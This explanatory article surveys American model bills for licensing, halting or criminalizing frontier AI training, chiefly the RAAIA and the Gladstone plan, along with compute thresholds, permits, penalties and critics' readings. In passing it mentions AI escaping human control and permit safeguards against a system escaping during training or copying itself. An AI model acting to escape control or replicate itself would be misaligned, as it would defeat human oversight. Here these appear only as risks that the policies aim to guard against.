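# Model bills to license, halt or criminalize frontier AI training, and how opponents used them

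## What a model bill is, and the three powers in dispute

A model bill is a complete legislative text that an outside group writes for lawmakers to adopt, in whole or in part. It has no legal standing until a legislator introduces it. Between 2023 and 2025, several American think tanks and advocacy groups wrote model bills for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day, usually those trained with the most computing power. A central example is the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 (RAAIA), by the Center for AI Policy, a Washington group that worried about AI helping terrorists build biological weapons or escaping human control. The group published a revised draft, the Responsible AI Act of 2025 (RAIA), a year later.

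The dispute is mainly over three powers these drafts would give the government: to require a permit for large training runs, to shut AI systems down immediately in an emergency, and to imprison people who break the rules. Opponents and some journalists cited the drafts as proof of what AI safety advocates really wanted, and they read much milder bills as first steps in the same direction.

Model bills, which outsiders write for legislators to pass, are an ordinary part of American politics. Business and interest groups draft thousands of them a year for state legislators, and these often become law with little scrutiny of their origins, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, a tool that traces copied text. Copying can be harmless. The National Press Foundation's *How to Report on “Copycat Legislation,” from Abortion to Critical Race Theory* points out that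 seat belt laws are nearly identical in many states. In AI, safety groups aren't the only ones drafting model bills. The policy writer Dean W. Ball drafted a statute that relies on transparency measures for only the largest AI developers, and in its opening findings he warns against a "proliferating patchwork" of state rules.

### From draft to law

Anyone may write a bill for Congress, but only a member may introduce one, as the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, explained in *Introducing a House Bill or Resolution* (2023). Members sometimes publish a discussion draft first to collect comments. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, did this with the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. In Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), they asked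 experts, stakeholders and the public to suggest changes before formal introduction. A discussion draft has the backing of legislators, which a think tank's text may never get, but neither has legal force.

After a bill is introduced in Congress, it receives a number and is referred to a committee, and most bills go no further. The committee's chair chooses which bills get attention. The committee can hold a markup on those bills, a meeting where members vote on amendments and on whether to send the bill to the full chamber. The House and Senate must then pass identical text. In the Senate, this usually requires three-fifths of members to vote to end debate. If the president vetoes the bill, two-thirds of each chamber must vote to override the veto (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress*, 2025).

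A bill's odds of becoming law are poor. House members introduced 11,430 measures in 2021 and 2022 and the House passed 944, or 8.3 percent, by the Congressional Research Service's count. That figure covers passage by the House alone and includes resolutions that could never have become law. A bill that Congress has not enacted by the end of its two-year term expires, and a sponsor who wants to try again has to introduce a new one. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and proposals, lists the bill of that name as defunct. Bills pending in December 2026 will also expire unless they are enacted before the current Congress ends in early January.

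States work in much the same way, with a governor in the president's place. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier AI bill called SB 1047 in September 2024. A year later he signed into law SB 53, a much lighter bill from the same state senator. People still argue about both bills.

Much of the dispute over model bills comes from confusion between these stages, and not only among opponents. An anonymous web article, *The Dawn of Regulation*, named three senators as leaders of the RAAIA and said the Senate had "unveiled" it, when the text was the Center for AI Policy's and the Senate had not unveiled it. The group's director, Jason Green-Lowe (2024), called the draft "the bill" in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* and urged Congress to pass it swiftly, when it was still a model bill. Official documents can also leave a bill's stage unclear. The U.S. House of Representatives'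 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is Obernolte's proposal for federal oversight of frontier AI. The copy on Trahan's website, dated July 22, 2026, has the standard opening of an introduced bill, but the space for its number is blank and a label further down reads "Discussion Draft".

### A ladder of regulation

Proposals also differ in how hard they press on a developer. From weakest to strongest, the usual options are these:

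| Kind of rule | What the developer must do | When the government steps in | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Publish a safety plan and report serious incidents | When a disclosure is missing or false | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Audits | Let an independent outsider check its safety practices | When an audit is missing or turns up problems | Illinois's SB 315 |
| Liability | Pay for harm its system causes | After the harm, usually through the courts | The civil liability part of the RAAIA |
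| Licensing | Get a permit before training or releasing a system | Before the activity starts | The permit part of the RAAIA |
| Prohibition | Not build the system | Before the activity starts, with no permit on offer | Proposed bans on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks |

Licensing is a big step up from a transparency law, which lets a company train whatever it likes as long as it publishes what the law requires. Under licensing, training is illegal until an official approves it, so a slow or hostile official can hold up a company that has done nothing wrong. Supporters answer that some harms are too large to compensate anyone for afterwards, so a rule that applies only after the harm is close to useless.

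The order is only rough. A severe liability rule could burden a developer more than a permit that officials issue within a week. One bill can also combine several kinds of rule. The Center for AI Policy's *Release* (2024) listed permits, hardware monitoring, civil and criminal liability, and emergency powers in the RAAIA. The word "license" can mislead. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license the organizations that check the largest developers' safety practices, but developers would not need a license to train a model.

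American legislatures have so far kept to the weaker rules, near the top of the table. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of state bills with European and industry rules by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones, close to existing company practice, became law. Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring outside audits. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024) concluded that a robust federal system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly require new legislation from Congress.

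### Emergency powers, fines and prison

Any of these rules can come with emergency powers, which let officials immediately halt training or use, or seize equipment, without the notice and chance to object that a company would normally get first. *RTFB*, a section-by-section reading of the RAAIA by Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi (2024), found that the bill's emergency powers extended to a general moratorium and the seizure of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The FRONTIER Act's version is narrower. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a fresh finding, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

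Even without such a clause, federal officials could use the Defense Production Act, export controls and the president's economic emergency powers on frontier AI, according to Bullock and colleagues. In June 2026 the government used export controls to block non-U.S. citizens from two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable, CSIS recounts. Because the government already has such powers, an emergency clause can also restrict their use. The FRONTIER Act, for example, would make its own procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophe.

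People add to the confusion by using "kill switch" for both a developer's duty to be able to shut down its own models and an official's power to order a shutdown. SB 1047 would have imposed the duty on developers.

To collect a civil penalty, which is a sum of money, the government sues and generally has to show only that a violation more likely than not took place. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt and can put a person in prison. The U.S. House of Representatives' text includes both kinds of penalty for defying an emergency order. The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation, so a week of defiance could cost $70 million. A person who willfully violates an order faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to ten years in prison, or both. The criminal penalty is the more serious threat because of the prison term,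 since its maximum fine is a tenth of the civil one.

A crime generally requires a forbidden act and what Foster (2021), in *Mens Rea*, calls a "mental element", meaning the defendant's state of mind. Suppose a law requires a permit for large training runs. A manager who reads a letter refusing her a permit and starts the run anyway commits a knowing violation. If her engineers warn her that a permitted run will probably exceed its limit and she continues without checking, she is reckless, because she saw a serious risk of breaking the rule and took it. An honest arithmetic error is neither knowing nor reckless, and might at most count as negligence. For a small class of offenses, the defendant's state of mind does not matter. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* lists explosives and toxic substances as typical subjects of these offenses.

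The distinction matters for any claim that a bill would jail AI researchers. Thezvi reads the RAAIA as making it a felony to train after being refused a permit or to knowingly break a permit's conditions, and as making some reckless violations misdemeanors carrying at most a year in jail.

### How bills measure a training run

Many of these bills use training compute to decide which models they cover. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is the speed of a chip. Policy documents sometimes mix the two up.)

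A common rule of thumb gives the total. A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, and it learns from text that software has cut into word-pieces called tokens. For each token, each parameter accounts for about two operations while the model makes its prediction, and about four more while the training program works out how to correct the error. That makes six:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

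Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This run is about six times over a threshold of 10²⁴ and would have to grow roughly sixteenfold to reach 10²⁶. The RAAIA's duties began at 10²⁴, although at that level it required registration and monthly testing and reserved permits for a higher tier. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act use 10²⁶, a threshold a hundred times higher, so the model in the example falls under the RAAIA but not the other two.

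The choice determines whether a law covers a handful of companies or many more. CSIS reports that, as of May 2026, the research group Epoch AI tracked three models above 10²⁶ FLOP and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. Epoch can count only the models it has estimates for, so the true numbers may well be higher. Compute is also an imperfect measure of danger. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he argued that smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered, or more so.

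### The camps and the question

The people in this dispute fall into four loose camps. Safety advocacy groups such as the Center for AI Policy think advanced AI could kill millions of people and want binding rules to prevent that. Libertarian and free-market policy groups see the permits as the greater danger; Will Duffield of the Cato Institute objected to the RAAIA as "prior restraint", a legal term for the government forbidding something in advance, usually speech. AI companies and their investors are harder to classify. OpenAI called for licensing in 2023, Anthropic later proposed a transparency framework, and in June 2026 OpenAI published a federal blueprint, which Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined provision by provision. Legislators do not divide neatly by party. Three Republicans and three Democrats put their names to the Great American AI Act draft. On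 the same day, the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *STATEMENT* (2026) dismissed it as a text that "does not meet the enormity of the moment", while the White House was wary of any strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

These camps disagree partly about whether the model bills showed the aims of the AI safety movement as a whole or only those of the people who wrote them. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2025) gives some support to both readings, since it offers the RAIA as a template that congressional offices may split up and also calls it "something like the minimum set of policies" that humanity needs. A separate question is whether opponents changed later laws by presenting the drafts as the movement's real program. That needs its own evidence, because the accuracy of a charge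 doesn't determine whether it affects votes.

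## Licensing proposals from 2023 to March 2024

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, senators from both parties and researchers at several leading labs supported licensing for advanced AI before any advocacy group had published a complete draft bill. On May 16, 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Altman told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be critical as AI systems grew more powerful (PBS, 2023).

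Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness what rules they would make if they were in charge for a day. Altman's first choice was a federal body that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke a license if a developer broke the safety rules, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing. He also wanted mandatory safety tests that a model would have to pass before release, and audits by independent experts.

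Senator Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, supported licensing at least as strongly. He said nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a license from a commission, and he wanted an agency with the power to put an AI company out of business. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, proposed something like the government's review of new drugs. A company would have to convince outside scientists that a system's benefits outweighed its harms before offering it to 100 million people. The main skeptic, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies, though she agreed when Graham pressed her that some tools might need a license. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, said she couldn't yet picture a licensing scheme for something so vast.

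Altman told Hirono that he wanted licensing for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, and not for what models could do at the time. When Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how a law should define its scope, Altman said that a compute threshold would be easiest, although it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a list of dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. He wanted open-source developers, researchers and startups to remain free to work below whichever threshold the law set.

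In his written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) was more cautious and asked the government to consider "a combination of licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much less restrictive than licensing, since a company can proceed as soon as it files the form.

Six days after the hearing, OpenAI called for an international authority to inspect the most capable systems and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury. In June, the executive director of CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

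Industry support also made people suspicious, since a rich company can tolerate a permit system that would ruin a small competitor. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the website of the AI education group fast.ai, went further. It argued that if AI became extremely powerful, limits on access would leave it to those who could afford to train models and those willing to steal them, and that such groups could become more powerful than any state. OpenAI's enthusiasm later faded, and by May 2025 Altman was telling senators that regulation should not "slow us down", as Fortune (2025) reported.

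### The case for licensing, and its authors' doubts

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made the most careful early case for licensing. Its 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and think-tank researchers. Not all of them endorsed every claim, according to a note on the first page.

The argument for licensing starts from three difficulties with frontier models. A model can have dangerous abilities that its developer did not expect or find in testing, users keep finding ways around safeguards, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. A company could therefore release a model, or have it stolen, before anyone knew it was dangerous. A fine would come too late, because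 nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

A license to release a model would work much like drug approval, with the developer showing that the model meets safety standards before selling it. But thieves can steal a model before its release, and companies use new models internally first, so Anderljung and colleagues also considered a license to develop one. This license might require a company to secure its systems against theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. They admitted that governments less often require approval this early. They cited as precedents experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate to fly, and laboratories that hold dangerous germs and toxins, which must register with the U.S. government and accept inspections.

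Licensing AI was a serious policy proposal in 2023. Jason Matheny, then head of the think tank RAND, called for a licensing regime, and 70 percent of respondents to an April survey supported having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance.

But they considered licensing "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate. They thought that no model yet seemed dangerous enough, and that licensing existing systems could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. As an example of a possible threshold, they suggested exempting every model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. Because algorithms improve, the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year, so they also suggested a formula that would lower the threshold over time.

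The paper also described how licensing could go wrong. It could concentrate power in the few companies that held licenses. Regulators would depend on those companies for expertise and might end up serving their interests (regulatory capture). Officials might stretch the definition of a dangerous model to cover far more than intended. Corrupt or authoritarian governments could abuse the power to stop AI development. The paper proposed remedies for some of these problems, such as subsidies for small firms and a waiting period before former regulators could work for companies they had overseen. On abuse of government power, it mostly raised questions about which agency should hold the authority and what should keep it in check, which would have done little to reassure readers who already distrusted government.

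### Chau's reading of the paper

Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, treated the paper as an admission in *No One Disagrees That AI Safety Requires Totalitarianism*, a post that appears to date from later in 2023. He wrote that many of its authors had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money and people into AI safety. In his view, they had independently concluded that "total authoritarianism is necessary" to protect humanity from AI.

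Chau reached this conclusion largely by restating the paper's claims in different terms. He recast unexpected capabilities as evidence that machine learning makes innovation easy, the difficulty of keeping a released model safe as the ease of building on it, and the spread of models as the constitutional right to share them. All three problems, he wrote, were synonyms for freedom. Near the end he put a similar message in quotation marks, in which the authors supposedly call for totalitarian crackdowns and declare that freedom must be eliminated. Chau wrote those words himself, and the paper contains nothing like them.

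The paper also contradicts several of his other claims. He wrote that the authors openly wanted regulatory capture, but the paper lists it as a danger and proposes ways to limit it. He described all the paper's evidence of harm as hypothetical, but it cites an experiment in which a drug-discovery program identified more than 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons. Nobody was hurt, however, and the program was not a general-purpose model. He also thought the paper's warning about cyberattacks referred to criminals hacking AI systems, when it was about AI finding weaknesses in other software.

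Chau's argument is serious even without the word "totalitarianism". A development license would let the government stop a company because of what its model might do, before anyone had proved harm. Chau expected officials to use that power to make companies censor people for them, as he believed had already happened with social media. He thought the plan was designed well enough to work unless legislators, voters or courts stopped it. The authors shared part of this fear, as their warning about stretched definitions shows. They and Chau disagreed mainly about whether a legislature can write limits that hold.

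Chau's label still doesn't fit. Drug makers, airlines and banks all need the government's permission to operate, and few people would call that totalitarian. He also conceded that the plan was aimed at AI and hardware companies, not ordinary users.

### Two senators and a new advocacy group

Licensing moved a little closer to legislation on September 8, 2023, when Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, announced a framework for a federal AI law. They led the subcommittee that had heard from Altman in May. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year, according to Inside Privacy (2023).

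The framework was an outline of a few hundred words. The text from Senator Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before release, governing its data and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would follow strong conflict-of-interest rules intended to make regulatory capture less likely. The framework would also let people sue AI companies for harm and would restrict exports of advanced models to China and Russia. It had no compute threshold, no emergency shutdown power and no prison terms for training without a license.

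The senators' framework went further than Altman or Anderljung and colleagues had in one respect, because its license would have covered products like GPT-4, which was already on the market. Altman had wanted to leave such products out. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, still called the framework "a strong and positive step", as quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*. The Center, then brand new, backed licenses for models like GPT-4 "wholeheartedly".

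In a hiring notice that fall, the Center for AI Policy (2023) described its own "proposed legislation" to create a federal authority that would license frontier AI development and monitor hardware, meaning the specialized chips that large training runs need. The proposal also included strict liability for severe harms, so a developer would have to pay for the damage its system caused even if it had been careful. The main structure of the RAAIA was therefore in place months before the group published the bill, although the short description mentions neither emergency powers nor prison. In October the group's executive director, Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher, urged a federal advisory committee to act "in the coming months" (Larsen (2023), in *NAIAC Public Comment*).

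The threshold caused trouble from the start. Commenters on the group's launch announcement thought it had overstated how few companies the plan would affect, and one guessed that its criteria would soon cover most people working with the best open-source language models. Some simple arithmetic explains why. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 10²⁷ FLOP with current methods, and that better algorithms halve the computation required every year. After ten years, the same abilities need only

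10²⁷ ÷ 2¹⁰ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A fixed threshold that starts near the danger point stops working within a few years. To last ten years, it would have to start about a thousand times below that point, where it would cover many harmless models. Letting officials change the threshold would avoid this problem, but it would give them the discretion that critics like Chau feared.

Open-source developers had the most to lose from a low threshold, because they publish their models' weights and can't control how they are used afterwards. By January 2024 they were objecting strongly. A post carried by Ben's Bites (2024) argued that many AI safety organizations had advocated bans that "would have criminalized the open-sourcing of models" already in use. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, written later, gives a milder account: most safety organizations have stayed neutral on open models, and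 the few whose policies would rule them out regard this as collateral damage. But a group with nothing against open models may still choose a threshold that outlaws them, and its motives make little difference to the developers affected.

Critics had already been arguing for months that safety proposals revealed an extreme program when the Center for AI Policy published the RAAIA in April 2024. The draft bill therefore did not start that argument, but it gave critics a more detailed text to quote.

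### The Gladstone plan

The most drastic plan of the period came out of a government contract. In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared, a State Department bureau that deals with weapons proliferation invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. The $250,000 contract went to Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on the technology, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who ran the company, wrote the report with Mark Beall, who had worked at the Defense Department. They consulted more than 200 people and delivered the report on February 26, 2024.

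The executive summary of *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) said AI poses risks comparable to those of weapons of mass destruction. The paper proposed that the executive branch begin with temporary safeguards and export controls. Congress would then create a Frontier AI Systems Administration to write rules and license AI development and deployment. Congress would also pass criminal and civil liability rules and define emergency powers for fast-moving incidents. Treaties and an international agency would come last.

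The full report, which TIME obtained before publication, said more bluntly that Congress should make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers would need the new agency's permission to train and deploy models above a lower threshold. The report also said officials should urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violators. Edouard Harris told TIME that open source was "generally a wonderful phenomenon" and that he and his colleagues had spent a long time looking for ways to avoid this recommendation. They made it because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safety training.

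The plan included an example with four tiers to show how the thresholds might work. The second tier began at 10²³ FLOP and the third, where a developer would need approval and could not publish the weights, at 10²⁴. The fourth, from 10²⁵ upward, was for models considered too dangerous for anyone to train for the time being. The 70-billion-parameter model in the previous section, at 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have needed approval. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP by one public estimate, which would put it in the forbidden tier a year after its release. TIME instead reported that the ban in the example would start just above GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. Estimates of GPT-4's training compute are rough, which may explain some of the mismatch. Either way, the example was far stricter than the one in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which had suggested exempting everything below 10²⁶ FLOP.

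The numbers came from what Harris and colleagues call the breakout timeline: how long it would take someone starting from scratch to train a system equal to the best in existence. Their example aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, under worst-case assumptions. In its simplest form, the calculation divides the computation a model needs by the speed of the available machines:

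2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP ÷ 4.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second ≈ 4.8 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 18 months

The government would have 18 months to notice a rogue project and stop it. If somebody discovered a training method that needed half the computation, the same machines would finish in nine months, and the government would have to tighten the rules to restore the original 18.

Many readers took the tiers as the authors' proposal. One of the authors replied online that every number illustrated how a regulator could calculate consistent thresholds, and that any specific figure would soon have been out of date. The executive summary supports this, saying that regulators should set their own thresholds and keep updating them. TIME had also told its readers that the level was an example. But the numbers were still the best available clue to how strict the authors wanted the system to be, and the agency, the permits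 and the ceiling on training were real recommendations regardless of the figures.

The recommendations came from a small contractor that a government office had asked for advice about a risk, but a hurried reader of TIME's article could easily have thought that Washington was planning to jail people for publishing AI models. The headline accurately attributed the warning to a "Government-Commissioned Report", but a line near the top of the article repeated, without attribution, that the U.S. government must act decisively. The report's first page states that the recommendations "do not reflect the views" of the State Department or the government, and TIME included this statement at the end of its fifth paragraph. The State Department did not respond to TIME's questions, including one about what it had decided to do.

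Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at CSIS, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training above a threshold. Federal policy at the time used such thresholds to decide which developers faced extra reporting and other requirements, and he expected that to continue, barring a shock. Beall was more hopeful about Congress. He had left Gladstone, and on the day TIME published its story he launched a political fundraising group, Americans for AI Safety, to get AI safety legislation passed by the end of 2024.

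## What the Responsible Advanced AI Act of 2024 would have done

The Center for AI Policy published the RAAIA on its website on March 11, 2024, two weeks after Gladstone AI delivered its report, and announced it to the press on April 9. The bill would have created a federal agency for advanced AI, required the agency's permission to train or release the most capable models, and let the president halt the whole field in an emergency. The Center for AI Policy's *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024) matched the draft to Line of Effort 4 of Gladstone's plan, though the group did not endorse every suggestion in the 284-page report. No member of Congress had agreed to sponsor the bill by April, according to a Politico Pro article quoted in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

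### The agency

The drafters named the agency the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration, almost the same name as in Gladstone's plan. The president would appoint its head, the Administrator, with the Senate's consent. *The Dawn of Regulation*, which outlines the bill's sections but is unreliable on who was behind it, gives a deadline of 180 days after enactment for setting up the agency.

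The act would have barred senior officials from owning AI stocks and from lobbying for three years after they left. It would also have excluded anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from these posts. Thezvi shared the worry about a revolving door between the labs and the agency but thought these limits might be too harsh. Most people who know how to evaluate a frontier model have worked at a company that builds them, so the limits would have ruled out many of the best candidates. To help with recruitment, the act would have let the agency hire faster than usual and pay 150 percent of base salary in many posts.

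Neil Chilson, an AI policy analyst at the Abundance Institute, said in Reason's *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI* that the agency would get its money from the fines and fees it imposed, giving it an incentive to impose more. The outline in *The Dawn of Regulation* also lists an authorization of funding, with grants for AI safety research, so fines and fees may not have been the only source.

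### Four tiers of concern

The bill sorted AI systems into four tiers, and a developer's duties depended on the tier.

| Tier | Which systems | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Low concern | Systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks; at first, anything below 10²⁴ FLOP | Nothing |
| Medium concern | Systems with a small chance of acquiring such a capability; at first, anything at or above 10²⁴ FLOP that fits no higher tier | Register the training plan and test the system every month |
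| High concern | Systems with at least one such capability, or with capabilities at or very near the frontier | Get permits |
| Extremely high concern | For the agency to define within 12 months | Meet deployment rules that the agency would write within 30 months |

The examples of major security risks were bioweapons, cyberattacks and fully autonomous AI agents.

Compute mattered mainly for separating low-concern systems from the rest, which a developer could do by arithmetic alone. The line between medium and high concern depended on what the system could do. The words "at or very near the frontier" also meant that the best models at any given time would count as high-concern, even if they turned out to be harmless.

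The starting line was low for 2024. President Biden's executive order of 2023 had used 10²⁶ FLOP, and no model on the market had crossed that, according to the Center for Data Innovation. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 11 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text reaches the RAAIA's line:

6 × (11 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

A model of that size can run on a good gaming computer. Thezvi, who supports most of the bill's aims, thought the threshold should have been higher. But the bill counted only the final training run, so a lab that used 5 × 10²³ FLOP on experiments and 9 × 10²³ on the final run would have stayed in the low tier, although its total exceeded 10²⁴.

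The duties in the medium tier were also fairly light. Before starting, the developer had to register who was training the system, where, for what purpose and the maximum computation they would use. It also had to give the system's final scores on benchmarks, standard tests that the agency would select. This puzzled Thezvi, since nobody has final scores before training begins, and the drafters may have meant a forecast. The developer then had to test the system every month. If the system scored 80 percent on any benchmark listed in the bill's definitions, the developer had to report the result and stop training, and the system moved up to high concern.

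The drafters left the definition of the top tier to the agency and listed questions for it to consider. These included whether the developer had a mathematical proof that the system was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably act as intended, and whether the system was inherently unable to help make weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help, or speed up science enough to harm national security. Thezvi thought the answer for any system in this tier would be no, or almost always no. In practice, then, the tier would have been a ban until somebody invented much better safety techniques, and Congress would have voted for it without knowing which systems it would cover.

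### Four permits and a fast track

A high-concern system would have needed separate permits for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The hardware permit would have covered one particular collection of machines, so a company that substantially expanded its data center would have had to apply again. The training permit would have covered one system with the features listed in the application. The weights permit would have let the holder possess one set of weights, and the deployment permit would have covered one final version for one set of users.

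Each of these steps has its own dangers. A model that is safe with a few researchers may not be safe with the general public. But AI companies change their products constantly, and the bill would have required a new application for every substantial change. Thezvi couldn't tell what counted as a new "feature". He asked Google's Gemini to interpret the clause, and its answer was that even a button for clearing the chat history might qualify.

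A grandfather clause would have protected existing systems. By September 1 each year, the Administrator would have had to check whether the thresholds for high concern were adequate and fix any that were not. As thezvi describes it, this duty would not have required the Administrator to check whether a threshold had become stricter than necessary.

Developers of specialized systems could have used a fast-track form of less than two pages. The bill's examples included self-driving cars, fraud detection, weather forecasting, search engines and image generators. Chilson wrote that the agency would govern AI "from weather forecasting to weapons", and Green-Lowe replied that the bill explicitly exempted weather models. By thezvi's account, weather models were on the list for the fast-track form, so a forecaster with a large enough model would have had some paperwork, though much less than a chatbot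 developer.

Eligibility for the fast track depended on a system's purpose, but thezvi would have preferred a test based on its abilities. Robins, a reader whose comments he published, worried about powerful models built for a narrow task. For example, predicting supply and demand very well might require a model of the whole world economy, even though the task sounds narrow.

The agency would charge application fees, with exemptions for research, fast-track and open-source applicants and some support for small businesses. The drafters did not set an amount.

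### How officials would score an application

The agency would have scored each permit application. The bill listed the factors to consider for each permit but let the agency set their weights and the passing score. The agency would have had to update its criteria at least once a year.

For hardware, the agency would consider whether the operator knew who its customers were and protected its machines against hacking and theft. For weights, it would consider similar precautions and how dangerous the weights were. An applicant for a training permit would have to describe the most capable system it intended to produce, explain why that was safe and offer a theory predicting how the system's abilities would develop. It would also need a plan for what to do if the predictions failed, which might include stopping the run completely, and safeguards against the system escaping during training. For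 deployment, the applicant would have to present evidence that the system was aligned and a way to monitor it and shut it down. The agency would also consider whether the system could spread by itself, improve other AI systems or help someone make a bioweapon.

Officials could attach conditions such as outside audits, watermarks on the system's output, a limit on computation and compulsory insurance.

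All four permits shared some criteria, including the applicant's "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. A company with a good safety plan could therefore lose points because officials didn't trust it. Thezvi understood why a regulator would want this discretion, since a company determined to get around the rules can satisfy almost any checklist. But he worried that an administration could use the criterion to refuse someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk. New companies would also be at a disadvantage because they have no reputation yet.

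### Open-source models

The agency would have had to weigh the risks and benefits of open-source systems fairly, and officials could not have automatically rejected an application because the system was open. The drafters recognized that an open model "might be difficult or impossible to remove from the market", but also that voluntary, transparent collaboration has benefits.

The scoring criteria made this promise hard to keep. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't trace who uses them, keep them out of particular countries, prevent later modifications or shut the system down. Users can also remove the model's safety training. Thezvi counted eight considerations for a deployment permit and concluded that an open model would fail five. He agreed with that outcome for dangerous models, but thought the drafters should have admitted that high-concern models with open weights would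 be illegal.

Chilson wrote that open-source projects would have to verify users' identities and ensure that each had a "legitimate, pro-social interest". Green-Lowe called the claim about tracking users false, citing the exemption from fees and the duty to treat open projects fairly. Neither provision rules out a tracking requirement, because a project can pay no fee and still have to track its users. Knowing customers' real identities was one of the criteria for a weights permit, so tracking users would probably have improved an open project's chances of getting one without being strictly required.

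### Judges, deadlines and appeals

The Administrator would appoint human officials called AI Judges. Three of them, selected at random, would review each application with help from private technical experts. The judges would have 60 days to approve it, reject it, add conditions or ask for revisions, although the drafters allowed for the possibility that the agency would have too few staff to meet this deadline.

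A rejected applicant could have appealed to the Artificial Intelligence Appeals Board, which would have had a fixed membership and the option to reconsider the whole case from the beginning. After that, the applicant could have sued in the ordinary courts.

Selecting judges at random makes it harder for a company to cultivate friendly ones, but it also means that similar applications may get different answers. Thezvi's main objection to the appeals was that they guarded against wrongful rejection rather than wrongful approval. A criminal court gives the defendant many chances because convicting an innocent person is the worst outcome. If the worst outcome is the release of a catastrophic model, a company should get one chance to win approval rather than three. That argument assumes the danger is real. A developer whose harmless model the first panel misunderstood would badly need the appeals.

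### The chip registry and civil liability

Owners of high-performance AI chips would have had to report them to a federal registry. According to Reason, it would have been a crime to "buy, sell, gift, receive, trade, or transport" even one covered chip without the required form. The registry would have let the agency notice a large unregistered cluster before anyone trained a dangerous model on it. The rules would also have applied to people who had nothing to do with training, such as a shipping company. The number of people affected depended on which chips counted as high-performance, and thezvi wanted the drafters to define that more specifically.

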